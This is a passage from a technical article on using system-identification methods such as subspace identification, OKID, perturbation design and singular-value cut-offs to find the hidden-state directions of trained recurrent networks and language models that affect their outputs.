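The three best-known versions differ mainly in how they weight the estimate of OL before decomposing it. *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods* (He, Ziemann and colleagues, 2025) writes the weighted matrix as W₁(OL)W₂ and lists the choices of W₁ and W₂.

| Method | W₁ (future outputs) | W₂ (past data) |
|---|---|---|
| N4SID | None | Square root of the covariance of Z |
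| MOESP | None | The same, after projecting out future inputs |
| Canonical variate analysis | Inverse square root of the covariance of Y_f, after projecting out future inputs | As in MOESP |

With the MOESP weighting, a singular value measures how much of the variation in future outputs the past predicts along one direction. Canonical variate analysis first rescales the outputs to equal variance, so its singular values are correlations between past and future. A small output that the past predicts closely then counts for more than a large one that it predicts loosely. In the last step, N4SID traditionally estimates the sequence of states and fits A, B and C to it, whereas MOESP computes A and C from O, as *Fast Randomized Subspace System Identification for Large I/O Data* (2023) explains.

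He and colleagues compared the weightings on a simulated system with one input, one output and one state. MOESP needed fewer samples than canonical variate analysis to separate the system from the noise, but its estimate of the system's decay rate was less accurate with one of the two methods of computing A. N4SID behaved almost exactly like MOESP.

There is another reason to prefer MOESP or N4SID for a trained network. A network without noise computes its outputs exactly from its state. If it is also close to linear, past inputs and outputs predict every visible direction almost perfectly, so the correlations in canonical variate analysis are all close to one and are little help in identifying which directions matter most.

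### Impulse responses from arbitrary inputs

Observer/Kalman filter identification (OKID) instead estimates the impulse response from the same records and passes it to the eigensystem realization algorithm. Juang, Phan and colleagues developed it in *Identification of Observer/Kalman Filter Markov Parameters* (1991) for large, flexible spacecraft. These spacecraft vibrate for so long after a pulse that a direct regression on past inputs would need too many coefficients.

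Their solution was to add My to the state equation and subtract it again, for a matrix M that they could choose freely. The state equation becomes

h(t+1) = (A + MC) h(t) + B u(t) − M y(t)

This describes the same system, but with the output treated as a second input. With a suitable M, the powers of A + MC vanish within a few steps, so the next output depends on only the last p inputs and outputs. Least squares can find the coefficients, and a recursion converts them to the Markov parameters of the original system.

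In the three-direction example, starting from rest, a direct regression needs 44 coefficients before the response falls below 1%. With past outputs included, two are enough:

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + u(t−1)

The first Markov parameter is the input coefficient, 1, and each later one is 0.9 times the one before. In general, p times the number of outputs must be at least the number of state dimensions being recovered.

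Juang and colleagues found that, with noisy data, the fitted coefficients describe a Kalman filter, the best linear estimator of the state for that noise. *An Information-State Based Approach to Linear Time Varying System Identification and Control* (2022) disputes the observer interpretation. In its experiments, the observer did not in general reproduce the fitted coefficients. The recovered Markov parameters were still correct, so the dispute doesn't affect anyone who only wants the impulse response. According to Vicario, Phan and colleagues, in *Generalized Framework of OKID for Linear State-Space Model Identification*, the method doesn't have to end with the eigensystem realization algorithm.

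Because the regression uses whole trajectories, the model describes a region of operation instead of one point. *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (Yapur, 2022) tested this on a simulated chemical plant with 41 outputs and chaotic behaviour. Two standard routines for linearising at a point gave very different results, and the worse one had average errors of up to nine times an output's normal value. The OKID model was only slightly better on average than the better routine, but its largest errors were clearly smaller.

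### Using the recorded hidden state

None of these methods gives directions in the network's own hidden state, because the recovered coordinates are arbitrary, as they are for impulse responses. But anyone who runs a trained network can save its hidden states. X is then known, and O can be estimated in the original coordinates by regressing future outputs on the present state. With Π for the operation that projects out the future inputs,

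Ô = Y_f Π Xᵀ (X Π Xᵀ)⁻¹

The rows of Ô span the estimated observability subspace, and ÔᵀÔ estimates W_o. Like a measured Hankel matrix, Ô usually has full rank, so the experimenter limits the rank with reduced-rank regression. This involves taking the singular value decomposition of the fitted outputs, ÔXΠ = PΣQᵀ, and keeping the first r columns of P. The columns of ÔᵀP_r are the corresponding hidden-state directions. Their ranking depends both on how far the state moved along each direction in the data and on how strongly that direction affects the output.

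The controllability subspace can be estimated in the same way. One can estimate K by regressing the recorded state on past inputs, as van den Berg and Bosgra did. Alternatively, one can estimate A and B by regressing h(t+1) on h(t) and u(t), then compute W_c from them.

Recording the state doesn't guarantee a better model. Sharma, Adibnazari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Model Reduction for Soft Robots via Lagrangian Operator Inference*, simulated a swimming robot with 231,336 degrees of freedom and fitted models to the first 1.5 seconds of a run. A 38-dimensional model from OKID, which used only inputs and outputs, predicted the next half second well, but a 16-dimensional model from dynamic mode decomposition with control, a regression on recorded states, did not. Dynamic mode decomposition with control first reduces the state to its directions of largest variance, and this step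 may have discarded directions that mattered later.

### Directions that the data never excite

A regression can only estimate the effect of something that varies. In the three-direction example, h₃ stays at zero in every record that starts from rest, so X Π Xᵀ has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudoinverse, assigns h₃ a coefficient of zero. The estimated observability subspace is then the line along h₁ instead of the plane spanned by h₁ and h₃, and h₃ cannot be distinguished from an unobservable direction.

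Directions that always vary together cause a different error. With the input that alternates between 1 and −1, h₁ and h₂ settle into a fixed ratio. Regressing the current output on the state with a pseudoinverse then gives 0.38h₁ + 0.49h₂. This fits the data perfectly, but the output is h₁ alone, so more than half of the weight is on the wrong unit.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error of a regression on recorded states contains the same kind of inverse, which can greatly amplify noise along weakly excited directions. Its basic analysis assumes noise that pushes the state in every direction, which makes the inverse easier to obtain. A trained network usually runs without such noise, so only its inputs and starting state provide variation. He and colleagues recommend checking the smallest eigenvalue of the regressors' covariance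 matrix. For a network, it is more useful to examine all the eigenvalues of X Π Xᵀ and to report directions with very small eigenvalues as untested instead of unobservable.

### Why future inputs have to be controlled for

Suppose the inputs in the example are correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at two steps and so on. The next output is 0.9h₁ plus the next input. An experimenter who regresses it on h₁ and h₂ alone gets 0.86h₁ + 0.37h₂, no matter how long the record is. Because h₂ mostly reflects the latest inputs, it predicts the next input, and the regression attributes some of that input's effect to h₂. Adding the next input to the regression gives the correct coefficients, 0.9 for h₁ and 0 for h₂.

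This problem is severe in language models because training makes their hidden states good predictors of the next token. Controlling for future tokens removes the bias in a linear network, but it also removes much of the variation in the state, which leaves less to estimate from. With the alternating input, it removes all the variation, since the state determines every later input. In a nonlinear network, a linear control can also leave some bias. If an output depends on the square of the next input and the state predicts that square, the regression can still attribute some of the effect to the state.

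### When a model reads its own output

Standard subspace identification assumes that inputs don't depend on the noise in earlier outputs. Mercère explains that N4SID, MOESP and canonical variate analysis are biased when a controller chooses inputs in response to outputs, because feedback correlates the future inputs U_f with the noise E. A language model generating text has the same kind of feedback, since each token it samples becomes its next input.

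How much this matters depends on the choice of output. If y is the vector of word scores, the network computes it exactly and E contains only rounding error and the effects of nonlinearity. *Subspace Identification using Closed-Loop Data* (2009), a master's thesis, confirmed in simulation that MOESP, N4SID and a third method recover the correct model from noise-free feedback data. If y is the sampled token, sampling adds noise to the output, and that noise re-enters the network through the next input.

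For a simple case, let the output be h₁ plus independent noise of variance one. Let each input be minus half the current output, plus an independent outside signal of variance one. Regressing the next output on the present state and the inputs on either side of that output gives these coefficients:

| Regressor | Correct coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ now | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Input before the output | 1 | 0.8 |
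| Input after the output | 0 | −0.4 |

The last input cannot have affected an output that came before it, but it still receives a coefficient because it contains information about that output's noise. More data would not correct this. Here the estimated direction is still h₁, but its score in W_o would be too low.

Regressing each output only on the inputs that precede it fixes the problem in this case and gives 0.9 and 1 again. Standard methods instead project all f future inputs out of every output at once. If the hidden state is not available, this fix is not enough, because the noise in one output also helps to predict later ones. The innovation estimation method, one of several that Mercère reviews, therefore estimates the noise one step at a time and adds that estimate to the regression for the next step.

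For a language model, a simpler option is to feed it fixed text that it did not write. Replaying the model's own text holds the inputs fixed during a perturbation, but in a passive record those tokens still depend on the scores that produced them. Text by other writers removes this feedback, but the state and the next token remain correlated. To remove that correlation too, the experimenter can store hidden states from many texts and continue each with tokens from an unrelated text. The network then processes unusual input, however, and its Jacobians may differ from those on ordinary text.

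When feedback can't be removed, an independent outside signal can help. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) injects a known random signal into the input and uses only the variation that correlates with it, a technique called instrumental variables. In a language model that samples its tokens, the random numbers that select them could serve as such a signal if the experimenter stores them, but a model that always picks the highest-scoring token has no such numbers. If the feedback rule is known, engineers can also compute the open-loop response from the closed-loop one, as Phan, Juang and colleagues do in *System Identification from Closed-Loop Data with Known Output Feedback Dynamics* (1992). The guarantees for these methods mostly cover linear systems. For nonlinear ones, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with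 Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that modelling the response to the outside signal reduces the bias without eliminating it.

### Passive records or deliberate perturbations?

| Data | What it identifies | Result for the three-direction example, from rest with random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Excited and visible part, in arbitrary coordinates | One unit that keeps 0.9 per step |
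| States, outputs and future inputs | Visible directions among those the data excite | Line along h₁ |
| States and past inputs | Directions that the recorded inputs drive | Plane of h₁ and h₂ |
| Kicks to the state, or gradients | Observability subspace near one run | Plane of h₁ and h₃ |
| Pulses into the input | Controllability subspace near one run | Plane of h₁ and h₂ |

Passive records are enough to find which of the directions that ordinary text excites also affect the output, provided the text varies enough to separate them. They are the only option when someone has saved activations but can no longer run the network. They cannot rule out an effect along a direction in which the recorded activations don't vary, so finding directions that are safe to edit requires perturbations or gradients.

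Fitting a single O to many contexts also averages the gains, as the Jacobian lens does, so the fit can miss a direction whose effect changes sign between contexts. An experimenter can fit each context separately or let the coefficients vary. *Linear Parameter-Varying Subspace Identification* (2020) covers systems whose coefficients follow a recorded signal, much as Mamba's do. Its method for feedback data requires both the input and that signal to be uncorrelated with future noise. Perturbing a stored run avoids these assumptions.

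## Which perturbations should be applied?

An experimenter who perturbs a stored run has to choose the location, size, direction and duration of each perturbation. A poor choice can hide a direction that matters or give it the wrong score.

Whether to perturb the input or the hidden state depends on the question. Input perturbations show how the input affects the output through the hidden state. Hidden-state perturbations show what effect an edit could have, even along a direction that no input moves, such as h₃ in the three-direction example.

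The timing of a kick within the time step also matters. If the code adds the kick after computing that step's output, the recorded response omits the kick's immediate effect. The W_o score of h₁ is then 4.26 instead of 5.26, and a direction that affects only the current output scores zero.

### How large should a kick be?

Suppose an output is y = tanh(h) and h = 0, where the slope is 1. A perturbation of 0.1 changes the output by 0.0997, which gives a squared gain of 0.99. A perturbation of 2 changes it by only 0.96, because the unit saturates, and the squared gain falls to 0.23. Pairing the perturbation with its opposite doesn't help, since tanh saturates equally in both directions.

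Very small kicks fail because the response is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and their rounding errors can be as large as the response itself. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, and a 16-bit number in the half-precision format holds about three. The table shows the effect on an output of 1 + tanh(h), with kicks of both signs and rounding only in the stored output. The correct score is 1.

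| Size of kick | Score with 32-bit output | Score with 16-bit output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, any perturbation of size between about 0.00001 and 0.1 gives a score within 1% of the correct one. In half precision, that range shrinks to roughly 0.03 to 0.1. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with three fewer bits of precision than half precision. In bfloat16, even a perturbation of size 0.1 gives a score of 1.03.

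For paired kicks of size c, the rounding error in the slope is roughly ε/c, where ε is the relative rounding error, and the error from curvature grows with c². The two balance near the cube root of ε. That is about 0.004 for 32-bit numbers, 0.08 for half precision and 0.16 for bfloat16, if states and outputs have a size of about 1. A real network rounds at every operation, so it is safer to find the limits by a sweep:

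1. Run the network in 32-bit arithmetic if possible, and choose a few test directions, including some with weak effects.
2. Start with a kick of about 0.00001 times the typical size of the state. Multiply it by three each time, until it exceeds the largest edit of interest.
3. At each size, compute the score from a pair of opposite kicks, taking the difference between their responses first.
4. Keep the range of sizes over which neighbouring scores differ by less than, say, 5% and the response keeps the same pattern across outputs.
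5. Choose a size within the range that all the test directions share.

If there is no stable range of kick sizes, rounding error becomes significant before the kicks are small enough for saturation to be negligible. Higher numerical precision may create a stable range, and backpropagation gives the small-kick limit without subtracting two similar outputs. An experimenter studying an edit of a particular size should use that size even if it lies outside the stable range, but the score then describes the edit rather than the linearised network.

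A score averaged over several kick sizes depends on which sizes are used, so scores from different sets of sizes are not comparable. The toolbox that Himpe maintains has several built-in sets. One uses 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the largest kick, and another uses 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times it. For the tanh unit and a largest kick of 2, the first set gives an average score of 0.51 and the second gives 0.80.

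### Axes, random directions and natural directions

Kicks along the n coordinate axes are enough for a linear network, but in a nonlinear one they can miss effects that occur only when two units move together. If the output is the product h₁h₂ and both units are at zero, a kick to either one alone doesn't change the output, but a kick of size c that raises both equally changes it by c²/2. This is a second-order effect, so the experimenter has to square the responses to opposite kicks before averaging them.

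Random orthogonal directions include such combinations. One way to generate them is to fill a matrix with random Gaussian numbers and take the orthogonal factor of its QR decomposition. But in a state with 1,000 entries, a random direction has only about 3% of its length along any given direction, so the response is weak if only one direction is visible. A larger perturbation strengthens the response but may also saturate other units.

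Haber, Molnar and Motter (2017), in *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks*, compared the two choices in a simulation of burning hydrogen with nine chemical species. They used W_o to decide which species to measure, then tried to reconstruct the rest. One version of W_o used kicks of 0.5 along the axes, and the other used random orthogonal directions with four sizes from 0.25 to 1. At each of the three sensor counts for which they report differences, the two versions gave the same reconstruction error to the precision given. In a larger combustion network, the random version took about ten times as long. So random rotations are not always worth the extra computing time, although a network with strong gating could give a different result.

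A third option is to kick along the principal components of the states the network visits on ordinary data. A few dozen components may cover most of the natural variation, and moderate kicks along them are less likely to create a state unlike any the network normally reaches. But these kicks miss dormant directions such as h₃. An experimenter who wants to find every direction an edit could use should add random kicks from outside the leading components.

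### Impulses, noise and sinusoids

A single impulse gives the response at each delay directly, but it puts all its energy into one step. If the recordings are noisy and the input size is limited, a longer signal gives a more accurate estimate. A pseudo-random binary sequence switches between +c and −c in a fixed pattern that has almost the same correlations as random noise. Over 127 steps it delivers 127 times the energy of one impulse of size c, which reduces the noise in the estimated response about elevenfold.

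An input with only two levels can't reveal some nonlinearities. A tanh unit given inputs of ±2 outputs ±0.96, the same as a linear unit with a gain of 0.48. White noise, which draws a new independent value at every step, covers many levels. But its occasional large values can saturate the network, so its average size has to stay further below the limit than a two-level input's.

A multisine is a sum of sinusoids at chosen frequencies. The experimenter can concentrate energy where the response is strongest and adjust the phases to avoid high peaks. If the Jacobians would stay constant without the perturbation, output at a frequency absent from the multisine indicates nonlinearity. Along a run of text, the Jacobians change even without the perturbation, which also creates new frequencies, so this test suits a network held at a fixed input.

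For linear systems, *Evaluating Time-Series Training Dataset through Lens of Spectrum* (2024) notes that estimation accuracy depends on the input's spectrum, not its waveform. The waveform still determines how much energy the input can carry under an amplitude limit. A trained network usually runs without noise, so long signals lose much of their advantage. Impulses, or small random perturbations averaged over repeated runs, also make it easier to match each response to the time of the perturbation that caused it.

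The recording also has to be long enough. When Haber and colleagues recorded 50 time steps of the hydrogen simulation, the sensors they chose from W_o did poorly compared with random choices, but the sensors they chose using 200 steps did well.

### Persistent excitation

A long signal can still contain too little information to separate the effects of successive inputs. An input is persistently exciting of order p if every weighted sum of p consecutive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is nonzero at some step. With several channels, the sum includes every channel at each of the p steps. A regression on the last p inputs needs an input that is persistently exciting of order p or higher.

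A constant input has order one, because each value minus the one before is always zero. Suppose an experimenter feeds a constant input of 1 into the three-direction example and waits until the output settles at 10. To fit the model

y(t) = a y(t−1) + b u(t−1)

the data require only that 10a + b = 10. The correct values, a = 0.9 and b = 1, satisfy this, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 5. More data of the same kind can't decide between them.

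A single sinusoid generally has order two, and a multisine with k frequencies has order 2k. White noise can reach any order if the record is long enough. The required length grows with the number of channels. For example, a regression on ten past inputs, each an embedding with 1,024 entries, needs at least 10,240 time steps. Full rank is only a minimum requirement, because some systems cannot be excited well by any bounded input.

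### Embeddings or tokens?

An experimenter can perturb a language model's embeddings by any amount in any direction, and can use small perturbations to measure the local Jacobians. However, real tokens may never move the state in some of the directions found this way.

Replacing one token with another tests a real input but gives no control over the size of the perturbation. The difference between two embeddings is often about as large as the embeddings themselves, and a change that large can saturate units, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly. There is also usually no token that gives the opposite perturbation needed to complete a pair.

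The experimenter can combine the two methods by moving the embedding in steps along the straight line from the original token to its replacement and comparing the change in the hidden state with the linear prediction at each step. This shows where the local controllability subspace stops describing the effect of the substitution. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, because an extra token shifts everything after it, and the comparison then mixes the effect of the shift with that of the substitution. Plausible replacements show which directions ordinary text can reach from that point, and random ones also reveal unusual states.

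### Letting early estimates choose later kicks

If only a few directions produce a response, part of most random perturbations lies along directions that produce none. Adaptive design uses the first results to choose the next perturbations. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes a large classical literature on input design but finds that researchers working on learned models have given the topic little attention.

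*Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes an algorithm that works in rounds. At the end of each round, it recomputes the best inputs, treating its current estimate of the system as correct. Each round is three times as long as the last, so the early rounds, which rely on poor estimates, use little of the total time.

An animal tolerates only so many stimulations, so neuroscientists have a strong reason to use few. In *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics*, Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues (2024) aimed to estimate a matrix H that maps a stimulation pattern u to each neuron's total response over time. They used recordings from mouse motor cortex, each covering 500 to 700 neurons and about 2,000 trials. In each trial, light activated a group of 10 to 20 neurons, which perturbs the hidden state directly rather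 than through an input.

If H has rank r, a stimulation outside its r effective input directions produces no response. The error in H then depends mainly on

(d − r) tr((VᵀΣV)⁻¹) + r tr(Σ⁻¹)

where d is the number of neurons, the columns of V are the effective directions, Σ is the sum of uuᵀ over all stimulations, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term falls when stimulations follow the effective directions. The second falls when they cover all directions, which is necessary because V is unknown at the start. With 663 neurons and a rank of 15, the weights are 648 and 15, so nearly all the effort should go into the effective directions once they are known. In practice, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that an equal split worked best.

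On models fitted to three of the four datasets tested, the method needed 1.5 to 2 times fewer stimulations than random or uniform designs to reach the same error. In a second test, on the real recordings, the algorithm chose the order in which to reveal trials that had already taken place. The gain ranged from none to a factor of two. The algorithm could choose from only 100 stimulation patterns, which probably limited the gain.

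A weakness of H for estimating a Gramian is that it sums responses over time before squaring, so positive and negative responses cancel. Consider a unit whose value is multiplied by −0.9 at each step. If the output reads it directly, it has the same W_o score as h₁, 5.26, but its total response is only 0.53, compared with 10 for h₁. A design based on H could therefore neglect this unit.

*Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience* (Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives different advice for linear models. It favours inputs that excite components that vary little, which passive recordings reveal least, use frequencies at which the system resonates, and target highly connected neurons.

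*Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (Müller, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated networks of 100 neurons with only three slow directions. Some networks had non-normal dynamics, meaning that the eigenvectors are not at right angles and a kick can grow before it decays. The paper also tested two methods of its own. "Hybrid" spreads stimulations evenly over the estimated slow directions. "Balanced" picks one of the three leading left eigenvectors of the estimated dynamics at random for each stimulation. The table shows how many stimulations each method needed to reach a target error, which is the same for the first two columns but different for the last.

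| Method | Slow dynamics, normal | Slow dynamics, highly non-normal | Whole network, highly non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | 56 | 116 | 83 |
| Ogino and colleagues | 116 | 313 | 74 |
| Hybrid | 16 | 42 | 88 |
| Balanced | 25 | 19 | 193 |

In the highly non-normal network, Balanced estimated the slow dynamics as well with 19 stimulations as random stimulation did with 1,000. But to estimate the whole network, Balanced needed more than twice as many stimulations as any other method. The best design depends on whether the experimenter wants a good model of a few strong directions or to rule out effects in all the others. The simulations were linear and every neuron was visible, which made the task easier than in a brain or a gated network.

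Müller and colleagues calculated a measure of the average error in the estimated dynamics for a two-dimensional system with very strong non-normality. It was 6 for even stimulation, 30 for the rule of Ogino and colleagues, and 3.3 for Balanced. Stimulations whose covariance was mostly proportional to the observability Gramian, W_o, also achieved 3.3, so an early estimate of W_o could guide later perturbations.

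If later perturbations follow early estimates too closely, they may never return to a direction that the first round missed. Wagenmaker and colleagues devote half of their stimulations to covering all directions, and Müller and colleagues stimulate a random neuron 20% of the time. Broad coverage matters more than the speed of the adaptive part when the goal is to find directions that are safe to edit.

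Choosing each perturbation adaptively also takes computation, and *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models* reports that the amount is considerable even for the simplest network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The computation is worthwhile when stimulations are scarce. Perturbing a trained network takes only computation, so adaptive design is worthwhile there only if choosing the perturbations takes less computation than it saves.

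### Kicking a simulated zebrafish

Perturbations can also test a model already learned from ordinary records. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, did this with a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit of 36 neural units they knew exactly. In two searches, a language model wrote and revised programs to predict the circuit's activity. One search had no information about the wiring, and the other had a list of the connections but not their strengths.

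Lueckmann and colleagues then started the circuit and each learned model from 37 states. In 36 of them, one neuron was fully active, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest were silent. In the last, every neuron was fully active. From each state, they ran the circuit and the models for 256 steps without visual input, once as if the fish were resting and once as if it were swimming, and compared each model's responses with the circuit's.

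| Average error | Best model without wiring | Best model with wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar visual patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction, new visual pattern | 0.140 | 0.0003 |
| Response to kicks, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Response to kicks, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both models were almost perfect on familiar patterns but differed greatly when neurons were kicked. In the true circuit, 24 of the 36 neurons are recomputed from other neurons at every step, so a kick to one of them disappears immediately. The model without wiring information instead carried information forward through these neurons. This mistake was hard to detect in ordinary records because the 24 neurons always vary together with the ones that drive them. The other model's wiring information ruled out the mistake in advance, which partly explains its success on these kicks.

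Lueckmann and colleagues also compared Jacobians, which they averaged over 11 states because saturation can hide a connection at any one of them. The error was 8.33 without wiring and 0.26 with it. But within each state, all the neurons had the same activity, so the test could miss connections that matter only when some neurons are active and others are not.

The perturbations were also extreme, since one fully active neuron among 35 silent ones is unlikely to occur in normal behaviour. Part of the error may therefore come from the models extrapolating to unusual states. The failure on the new visual pattern suggests that extrapolation isn't the whole explanation. Smaller perturbations around recorded states would separate extrapolation error from error in familiar states.

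## How many of the estimated dimensions are real?

Error usually gives a measured O or Hankel matrix full rank, so the experimenter has to decide which small singular values come from the network and which come from the measurement. The answer depends on the size and source of the error.

### Sources of error

| Source | Behaviour | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Depends on the number format | Repeat in higher precision |
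| Nonlinearity | Shrinks with the size of the kick | Halve the kick |
| Finite horizon | Leaves out late responses | Double T |
| Finite sampling of contexts or random signs | Shrinks as the sample grows | Compare separate samples |
| True randomness, such as dropout or sampled tokens | Changes at every repeat | Repeat the same run |

Only the last two errors shrink when the experimenter averages more data, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as in the one-state linear system that Tsiamis and colleagues use as an example. The first three stay much the same across repeats, so close agreement between repeats doesn't show that they are small. The finite horizon is an error only relative to a longer one, since a W_o computed over ten steps is exact for those ten steps.

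### How far an error can move a singular value or a direction

Let Ô = O + E, where E is the error. Its largest singular value, ‖E‖, is the largest false response that a unit kick can produce. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of O changes by more than ‖E‖. If O has r nonzero singular values, the spurious ones in Ô are therefore at most ‖E‖, and the smallest real one is at least σ_r − ‖E‖. The real values are certain to stay above the spurious ones only if σ_r is more than 2‖E‖. *Optimality of Gradient-MUSIC for spectral estimation* (2025) applies this argument to a noisy matrix of signal samples. *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (Sun and Wang, 2025) relies on error bounds for Hankel matrices that similarly require the error to be at most half the smallest real singular value.

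Wedin's theorem does the same for directions. Let θ be the largest angle between a vector in the estimated subspace and its closest match in the true one. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) proves that, if ‖E‖ is smaller than σ_r − σ_{r+1},

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ_r − σ_{r+1} − ‖E‖)

If an experimenter perturbs each hidden unit in the three-direction example and records the output for only two steps, the rows of O are (1, 0, 1) and (0.9, 0, 0.8), and its singular values are 1.86 and 0.054. If the recording continued indefinitely, they would be 2.79 and 0.49. Suppose the measurements contain an error of size 0.1 that gives h₂ a false response with the same pattern over time as the response of the weaker visible direction.

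| | Two steps | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| True second singular value | 0.054 | 0.49 |
| Range that Weyl's inequality allows | 0 to 0.154 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| Value with this error | 0.114 | 0.50 |
| Tilt of the second direction towards h₂ | 62° | 12° |
| Largest tilt that Wedin's theorem allows | No limit | 15° |

The stronger direction is unaffected in both cases. With two steps, the second direction has a measured singular value of 0.114, which is larger than the error, but it now points mostly along h₂, which the output never reads. A measured value slightly above the error shows that there is some real response, but the estimated direction can still be badly wrong.

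A longer recording helps here because h₁ and h₃ decay at different rates, and the difference takes time to show. But if every recorded output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error also grows as the recording gets longer. The error is about 0.2 for two steps, 0.55 for 20 and 1.5 for 200, while the second singular value rises from 0.054 to 0.47 and then only to 0.49. Recording beyond about 20 steps adds mostly noise, so it is better to repeat the same 20 steps and average the results.

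These comparisons are somewhat pessimistic. Wedin's theorem gives a single error bound for both sides of the matrix, the hidden-state directions and the output patterns. *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) shows that with random noise the shorter side is more stable, which is the hidden-state side if the experimenter records many more outputs than there are hidden units. The theorem also covers the worst possible error, and according to *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024), such a bound can be loose or uninformative for random noise. Each singular value still has to exceed the noise, but the gap to the next one can be much smaller than the theorem requires. Error from nonlinearity isn't random, however, so the worst case remains the safer assumption for a network that runs without noise.

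### Directions with nearly equal singular values

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives an example of how unstable a single direction can be. In terms of a Gramian, suppose two hidden units have scores of 1.01 and 0.99 and no cross term, so the leading direction is the first unit. An error of size 0.014 can change both scores to 1 and add a cross term of 0.01, which rotates the leading direction by 45°, to the diagonal between the two units. However small the difference between the scores, an error of similar size can cause the same rotation.

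The plane that contains both units hardly moves. If every other direction has a score of zero, an error of 0.014 tilts it by less than one degree. Any pair of directions that spans the plane describes it equally well, so the experimenter should report the plane and not interpret either direction alone. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds the error in an individual singular vector only when its singular value has a clear gap on both sides.

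### Seven cut-offs for one set of singular values

There are many rules for deciding where to cut off a list of singular values. To compare them, take a matrix with 50 singular values, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and no noise, so that all 50 dimensions are real.

| Rule | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative tolerance, 64-bit precision | Rounding is the only error | 50 |
| Relative tolerance, 1% of the largest value | Anything weaker is noise or unimportant | 44 |
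| Effective rank, exponential of the entropy | A graded summary is enough | 25 |
| Retained energy, 99% of the summed squares | Only the total response matters | 22 |
| Gavish–Donoho, noise level unknown | White noise, and few real dimensions | 15 |
| Effective rank, summed squares over the largest | A graded summary is enough | 5.3 |
| Largest gap between neighbours | Real and spurious values form separate groups | 1 |

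These results are all calculated correctly. The singular values of trained networks often fall off smoothly, with no natural cut-off.

Some of the rules have further weaknesses. With a relative tolerance, rescaling one hidden unit can change whether a direction is counted. A retained-energy threshold can discard weak directions that matter later, as in the channel flow described earlier. Effective rank gives a number of dimensions but doesn't identify the directions.

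Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived a singular value threshold for recovering a large low-rank matrix from noisy measurements. For an n-by-n matrix with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every entry, the singular values of pure noise reach about 2√n σ. The threshold that minimises the squared error is higher, (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ. If the noise level is unknown, the threshold is 2.858 times the median singular value. These constants change for matrices that aren't square. With ten times as many rows as columns, 2.31 becomes 1.58 (with n as the number of rows) and 2.858 becomes 1.61.

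The threshold is set above the noise because the estimated directions of a component just above the noise are far from the true ones. In Gavish and Donoho's example, a 100-by-100 matrix has real singular values of 1.7 and 2.5, which noise inflates to about 2.29 and 2.90. The noise itself reaches about 2, so both values stand out on a plot, but the smaller is dropped because it falls just below the threshold of 2.31. The theory predicts that its estimated direction is about 36° from the true one, so including it would add slightly more error than it removes. Gavish and Donoho calculate that including a component that barely clears the noise gives about five times the error of leaving it out.

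For a trained network, the rule's assumptions often fail. In the smooth example above, the median singular value comes from real structure, so the rule treats real structure as noise. A Hankel matrix also violates the assumption that errors are independent, because it repeats each measured response, including its error, many times. In *ScreeNOT*, Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020) extend the threshold to correlated noise of unknown structure, but they assume that the noise's singular values stay within a fixed range as the matrix grows. A purely random Hankel matrix does not meet this condition.

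### Permutation tests

Parallel analysis estimates the noise level from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the usual version, which starts with a table of samples by variables.

1. Shuffle each column independently, which keeps the variance of every variable but destroys the relationships between them.
2. Repeat this, 19 times by default, and compute the singular values of each shuffled table.
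3. Keep the first dimension if its singular value exceeds the chosen percentile of the largest shuffled ones, then compare the second with the second, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites several comparisons in which this method was among the most accurate. The method's main weakness is that a very strong dimension can hide weaker ones. Suppose the noise in a 100-by-100 table has a standard deviation of 1, so its singular values reach about 20. Adding a dimension with a singular value of 100, spread evenly over the columns, doubles the variance of each column. The singular values of the shuffled tables then reach about 28, so a real second dimension with a singular value of 25 fails the test.

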